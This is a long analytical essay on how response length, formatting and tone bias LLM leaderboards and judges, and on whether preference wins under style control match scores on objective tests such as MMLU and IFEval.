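
| Feature | All four features | Length only | Formatting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.267 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | – | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | – | 0.044 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | – | 0.056 |

Length matters most by a wide margin. If two models are otherwise equal and one gives an answer one unit longer on the normalized scale, that model's probability of winning is logistic(0.249), or about 56%, ignoring ties. One unit is probably one standard deviation, but the post only calls the features "normalized", so the number of extra words that corresponds to the 56% is unknown.

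Without length in the regression, the formatting coefficients are roughly two to four times as large. Longer answers tend to have more lists and bold type, so those coefficients then include some of the effect of length.

An effect this large can reorder a leaderboard on which many models are close together. When LMSYS controlled for all four features, two of the models tied for 6th place fell, GPT-4o-mini to 11th and Grok-2-mini to 18th, while a third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose to 4th. Formatting affected some models' ranks despite its small coefficients. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, and to 10th when it also controlled for formatting. The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first throughout.

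### Tone, loading time and current practice

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji counts and tone to the Arena regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of each response on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Length remained the largest factor, with a coefficient of 0.238. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a negative tone −0.043, so voters somewhat preferred positive answers. Emojis made almost no difference (−0.004). In the adjusted ranking, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose.

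Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives a separate estimate, from people who used the company's chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These appear to be outright wins, with ties making up the other 13%. A 2,000-token difference is very large, well over a thousand words, and the win rates are raw, so they partly reflect which models write long answers.

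Scale then controlled for length, markdown and loading time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, fell from first to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat moved up from second to first.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. The controlled version appears to be the default for ordinary chat. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made the plain Bradley-Terry model, without style control, the default for search in August 2025 because style had different effects there. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style coefficients for text had been fairly stable up to July 2025.

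In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons, and found two further biases in these votes. Voters favored the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the regression.

### Whether the controls remove too much

The main objection to all of these controls is that an answer may be longer because it is better. Suppose a model writes out its working on maths questions and gets more of them right than the baseline. On everything else it matches the baseline in length and quality, so all of its advantage comes with longer answers. Unless the instruction term happens to capture the difference, the regression will attribute the wins to length, and the controlled win rate will fall to about 50% even though the model is better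 at maths.

LMSYS gives much the same example and warns that its analysis is observational. Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects length, which affects the verdict. Their method estimates the part of a model's effect that does not pass through length. This is the right quantity only if the extra length is padding rather than useful content, and the regression does not show which it is.

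Loading time is the clearest example of the problem. Scale's users tended to prefer the slower answer, perhaps because they took a long wait as a sign of careful thought. When Scale controlled for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second to seventh. But extended thinking takes time, and Scale found it helped on difficult prompts, so the control probably removed some of that advantage along with any bias toward slow answers.

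Tone raises a similar difficulty. In the Arena data, very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues suggest this is because some users asked a model to make fun of them. For those users, a harsh tone was part of following the instruction.

A control can also remove too little. Extra detail may improve a travel plan but spoil the answer to a yes-or-no question. A single length coefficient applies the same correction to both, so it will correct too much for the travel plan and too little for the question.

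Reporting the raw and controlled scores together is better than replacing one with the other. A model that wins on both is unlikely to be winning only because its answers are longer. If the control reverses the result, the preference data can't show whether the extra length was useful.

### Experiments that rewrite the answers

A more direct approach is to change only an answer's length. The padding tests by Soumik and by Lukassen and colleagues do this for LLM judges. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) develops a more elaborate version for reward models, which score answers during training.

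Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to change one attribute, such as its length. GPT-4o also tended to fix typos and tidy the formatting, so comparing the original with the rewrite would mix the effect of length with the effect of tidying. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite back toward the original length, and compared the two rewritten versions. GPT-4o has tidied both, so the effect of tidying should cancel out.

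To check the method, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should have almost no effect on its score. Comparing the original reviews suggested an effect, as did comparing originals with single rewrites, and the apparent effect grew as they added more typos. With two rewrites, the estimate stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues then tested several leading reward models. The estimated effect of length was much larger when they simply compared the scores of long and short answers than when they used the double rewrite. They conclude that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artifact of the simple comparison. One of the models was a revision of another, meant to reduce length bias among other faults. Measured by the double rewrite, it had improved less than it first seemed to, and it may have started to penalize complexity. Critics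 of length control worry about this kind of over-correction.

This only partly supports the objection. Reber and colleagues did not test Arena voters or AlpacaEval's judge, and their method is less suited to length than to typos. When GPT-4o shortens a long answer, it has to leave out detail. When it lengthens the result again, it has only the short version to work from, so much of what it adds may be padding. A small effect could mean that padding does little to raise a reward model's score, while the detail in the original answer might still have raised it.

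*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests judges with a simpler design. It starts with pairs in which one answer is known to be better, then has GPT-4o make only the worse answer about 50% longer, using redundant phrasing and no new facts. If a judge then switches to the worse answer, the padding is the likely cause, although GPT-4o's tidying could also contribute, since there is no second rewrite to control for it.

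LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and markdown in the Arena, but the sentiment analysis in April 2025 was still observational.

### What a controlled score can still miss

A regression can only correct for the features it includes. If some of the gain from Zhao and colleagues' rewritten training responses came from bullet points or a more polished tone, a length control would leave that part of the gain in the score. Style control would adjust for the bullet points, but not for word choice or the order of the material.

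Controlled win rates also depend on the judge. Dubois and colleagues recalculated some of them with other judges. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large. The order of the five models they compared stayed the same, so the ranking depended less on the judge than the scores did.

Developers can also train a model to appeal to voters. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the Arena that differed from the one it released to the public. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was meant "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, arranged to add the public version and changed their policy. The experimental model's fall under sentiment control suggests that its style and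 tone explain part of its success.

Developers also don't have to commit to one version in advance. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, a reply to critics of the site, confirms that developers may test as many private variants as LMArena has capacity for. They can then release the one voters like best. Style control will adjust for that variant's length and formatting, but not for anything else in its manner that appealed to voters.

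Researchers have even obtained high length-controlled win rates with answers that contained no useful information.

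## Checking preference wins against tests with verifiable answers

An answer with no useful information would do no better than chance on a test with an answer key. On a multiple-choice exam such as MMLU, the model picks an option that is either right or wrong. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, a program checks whether an answer meets a stated constraint, such as using a keyword at least three times. Some constraints concern style, such as a word limit, but whether an answer meets them is still a matter of fact.

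These tests miss much of what people want from an assistant. An answer key can't be used to judge whether a travel plan is clear or a cover letter is persuasive, and a multiple-choice exam involves no writing. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which may answer a question with more questions, averages 53.1% on the four exams that Zhao and colleagues used. Their best fine-tuned version is a far more useful assistant but averages only 56.5%.

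### Knowledge tests and the longest responses

Zhao and colleagues chose these exams from the Open LLM benchmark, a standard collection of six tests. They kept ARC (science questions), MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and Winogrande (a test of common sense). They dropped GSM8K (school maths problems) because all their models did very badly on it.

They also dropped HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a text, because LIMA had an unfair advantage. HellaSwag and LIMA's training data both draw partly on wikiHow and share several articles, including one on teaching a child to use scissors. LIMA's HellaSwag score was also suspiciously high.

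On the remaining four tests, training on all of Alpaca added almost nothing to the pretrained model's 53.1%. AlpaGasus and Alpaca-1k-longest each added about one point. Training on LIMA raised the score to 55.9%, and training on the rewritten version of the longest responses raised it to 56.4%.

So the plain longest-response model beat LIMA with both LLM judges and trailed it by nearly two points here. The contrast is sharper for AlpaGasus. GPT-4 strongly preferred the longest-response model, yet the two had about the same average on these tests. (With Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, the longest-response model did about as well as LIMA.)

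The rewritten responses did beat LIMA, but most of their gain came from one test.

| Test | Llama-2-7B, pretrained | Llama-2-7B, rewritten responses | Llama-2-13B, pretrained | Llama-2-13B, rewritten responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 52.99 | 56.74 | 59.64 | 61.95 |
| MMLU | 46.56 | 46.82 | 55.63 | 55.86 |
| TruthfulQA | 38.97 | 49.59 | 36.92 | 41.74 |
| Winogrande | 73.72 | 72.45 | 76.09 | 75.85 |

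TruthfulQA accounts for about four fifths of the 7B model's gain, while the score on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, barely changes. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the new responses, so the 7B model may have picked up some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's caution about popular myths, which would be a real but narrow improvement. The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts flat MMLU scores like these.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the models on three tasks that involve summarizing long texts, scoring each summary by its word overlap with a reference. The model trained on the longest responses and AlpaGasus scored within half a point of each other on all three. Training on long responses did no obvious harm where brevity matters, but it didn't produce a lead close to the one in GPT-4's judgments.

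### Following explicit instructions

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on different selections of 1,000 Alpaca examples and tested the resulting models on IFEval. Under strict scoring, the model trained on the longest responses met every constraint in 19.41% of prompts. The figure was 26.80% for a model trained on examples selected for diversity, using a method that favours examples that activate new internal features. Training on all 52,000 examples gave 36.23%.

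With the same pretrained model, Zhao and colleagues' judges preferred the version trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses to the version trained on all 52,000 examples. In Yang and colleagues' test, however, the full-Alpaca version followed instructions nearly twice as often as the longest-response version. Some of that difference may come from the amount of training, since three passes through 52,000 examples is about ten times as much as 15 passes through 1,000.

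The advantage of diversity-based selection did not hold in every comparison. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-2-7B, the longest responses scored 20.33%, slightly ahead of their two diversity-based selections. On five tests of knowledge and reasoning with Llama-2-13B, the longest 1,000 Alpaca responses averaged 47.3%, compared with 46.4% for the same diversity-based selection and 45.1% for the full dataset. Most of their lead over the full dataset came from GSM8K, where they scored 21.4% against 13.9%. Yang and colleagues call the differences between selection methods on these tests marginal.

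Their models trained on 5,000 Evol-Instruct examples allow a more direct check, because the paper gives both preference and objective scores for the same four selections. In the table, "topic tags" selects examples to cover as many kinds of request as possible, "no near-duplicates" skips examples that resemble those already chosen, and "new features" is the diversity-based method described above.

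| Selection | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | IFEval, strict | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic tags | 3.42 | 6.08 | 32.72 | 55.13 | 22.74 |
| No near-duplicates | 4.91 | 9.55 | 30.50 | 55.80 | 25.25 |
| Longest responses | 5.86 | 7.04 | 27.54 | 54.73 | 20.47 |
| New features | 19.61 | 22.81 | 31.98 | 55.23 | 23.20 |

The longest responses rank second on raw win rate but last on all three objective tests. Controlling for length moves them down to third, closer to their objective results. Even with this control, win rate is a poor guide to the other selections' objective results. The topic-tag selection has the highest IFEval score but the lowest win rate, with or without the control. The new-features selection has more than three times the raw win rate of any other, but no comparable lead on the objective tests. Four models is a small sample, and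 the MMLU scores are too close to rank.

### Evidence in favour of length

Models trained on long examples score higher on some tests, and these scores are better evidence than the correlation Yang and colleagues found between text length and active features.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, used two much larger datasets: OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million examples, and the English part of WildChat, with over 440,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They selected 10,000 examples with each of several methods and fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B on each set. They then averaged the models' scores on reasoning, maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. They also drew 10,000 examples at random five times, which shows how much the average varies by chance.

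None of the more elaborate methods consistently beat random selection by a clear margin. Selecting by token length did better with Llama-3-8B, but not with Qwen2-7B.

| Model and dataset | Five random draws | Long examples | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, OpenHermes | 51.64 to 54.01 | 56.23 | 57.17 |
| Llama-3-8B, WildChat | 52.79 to 54.35 | 55.51 | 54.58 |
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 57.04 to 59.26 | 58.20 | 59.73 |
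| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 58.52 to 59.55 | 58.58 | 61.65 |

No judge scored these tests, so a judge's length bias can't explain the Llama-3-8B gains. Training on long examples from OpenHermes raised the model's strict IFEval score to 48.43%, above all five random draws, whereas Yang and colleagues had found that training on long responses gave weak results on that test. Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker pretrained models benefit most from long texts. With 50,000 examples instead of 10,000, the long examples kept their advantage on WildChat, but the best random draw scored slightly higher on OpenHermes.

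They selected for variety as well as length, first sorting the examples into clusters of similar ones and then choosing by length within each cluster. The variety may be essential. Another of their methods picked the examples that were hardest for the model to predict, which in practice meant long responses to simple instructions. With that method on OpenHermes, Llama-3-8B averaged 47.59 without clustering, far below the worst random draw, and 52.52 with clustering.

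Jia, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively*, found a much larger effect without any clustering. Llama-3-8B averaged 57.84% on seven objective tests when they trained it on the 5% of Alpaca with the longest responses, and 47.41% when they trained it on all of Alpaca.

Much of that ten-point gap probably comes from damage done by training on the full dataset. Xia and colleagues measured the pretrained Llama-3-8B at 55.1% on school maths and 65.3% on MMLU. Jia and colleagues' model trained on all of Alpaca scored 20.0% and 52.2%, and their model trained on the longest responses scored 56.5% and 59.1%. The two groups may have run the tests a little differently, but training on the long responses seems mainly to have done less harm to what the model could already do.

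Jia and colleagues also had no random 5% sample, so their results don't separate the benefit of choosing long responses from the benefit of training on less of a poor dataset. Comparing length with the existing selection methods they tested is fairer, because those were also limited to 5%. Three of these methods averaged between 53.49% and 56.51% on Alpaca, still below selecting by length. When GPT-4 had written the responses to the same instructions, selecting by length scored lower than two of the three, and on Evol-Instruct all four methods scored within a point of each other. Selecting by length seems to work well when many of the short responses are bad.

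### Judges' preferences and measured ability

Before anyone trained on the longest responses, researchers had found that high preference ratings did not always reflect ability. Zhao and colleagues recount how Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. People and LLM judges rated the imitations nearly as highly as ChatGPT, but on standard tests the imitations were no better than the pretrained models, and sometimes worse. In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) trained another family of models on LIMA and found that they did not match Alpaca-trained versions on tests without an LLM judge.

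*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same split among leading models by comparing the results of eight of them on four leaderboards. HELM and LiveBench use questions with known answers, Chatbot Arena uses human votes, and Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge. HELM and LiveBench correlated with each other at 0.94, and the two preference leaderboards at 0.81. Chatbot Arena's correlations with the two objective leaderboards were 0.65 and 0.68, while Arena-Hard's were lower, at 0.51 and 0.40.

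The abstract's claim that LLM judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures is stronger than these figures support. The correlations are all positive, and eight models are too few to estimate them precisely. Comparing only top models also tends to lower a correlation, because their abilities differ less.

To find out what the judges were rewarding, Feuer and colleagues had four of them rate answers on five criteria as well as overall. Across the models tested, the overall rating correlated with style at 0.999, completeness at 0.963, correctness at 0.881, safety at 0.727 and conciseness at 0.114. This doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, because a judge that favors an answer for any reason may rate it higher on every criterion, and correctness also correlated highly with the overall rating.

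Their next experiment is better evidence because it changed the answers. They altered every answer from their top-scoring model in the same way and measured how much its Arena-Hard score fell.

| Change to every answer | Share of score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

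The compressed answers were supposed to keep every factual claim, so a loss of 63% is a heavy penalty for brevity. It is less clear that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, penalized sarcasm more than inaccuracy, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer, while the error was a single fact that the judge may not have detected. Whether the judge missed the error or gave it little weight, the result is equally bad for users.

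Feuer and colleagues then built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with 152,380 questions in total. They ran it on versions of Llama-3-8B before and after preference optimization, a second stage of training that uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
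|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

In every case, preference optimization raised the judge's score and lowered world knowledge. The Magpie model's Arena-Hard score more than doubled. Its safety score rose five points, so the extra training had some measurable benefit, but the changes in instruction following were all within the margin of error.

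Before preference optimization, Tulu had the lowest Arena-Hard score of the three datasets and the highest scores on all three objective measures. A developer choosing between these datasets by Arena-Hard alone would have picked Magpie, which scored lowest on instruction following and safety.

Feuer and colleagues compared a wider range of fine-tuning datasets and found that larger ones gave better objective scores, especially for instruction following, but not better Arena-Hard scores. They present this as evidence against LIMA's claim that a small curated set is enough. But the datasets also differ in many ways other than size, and Jia and colleagues' results show that adding more of the same poor data can make a model worse.

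### Style as a benefit to users

A developer could fairly reply that a style win is a real gain, because people value presentation. If two answers contain the same facts, the one that is easier to read is better. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, fine-tuning can improve little besides presentation, so LIMA's wins would be a success even if they came entirely from style. Feuer and colleagues, who criticize LLM judges, acknowledge some value in matching what an average person prefers.

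The reply works best where readers can tell whether an answer suits them. Someone who asks for a cover letter can judge its tone, and the version they prefer is probably better for them. The reply works less well for facts the reader would have to look up. In Wu and Aji's experiment, crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, even though acting on those errors could have left them worse off.

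The judge's preferences must also match the user's. In Soumik's tests, most of the LLM judges chose markdown far more often than people did. A model tuned to those judges' preferences would use more headings and bullet points than its readers want.
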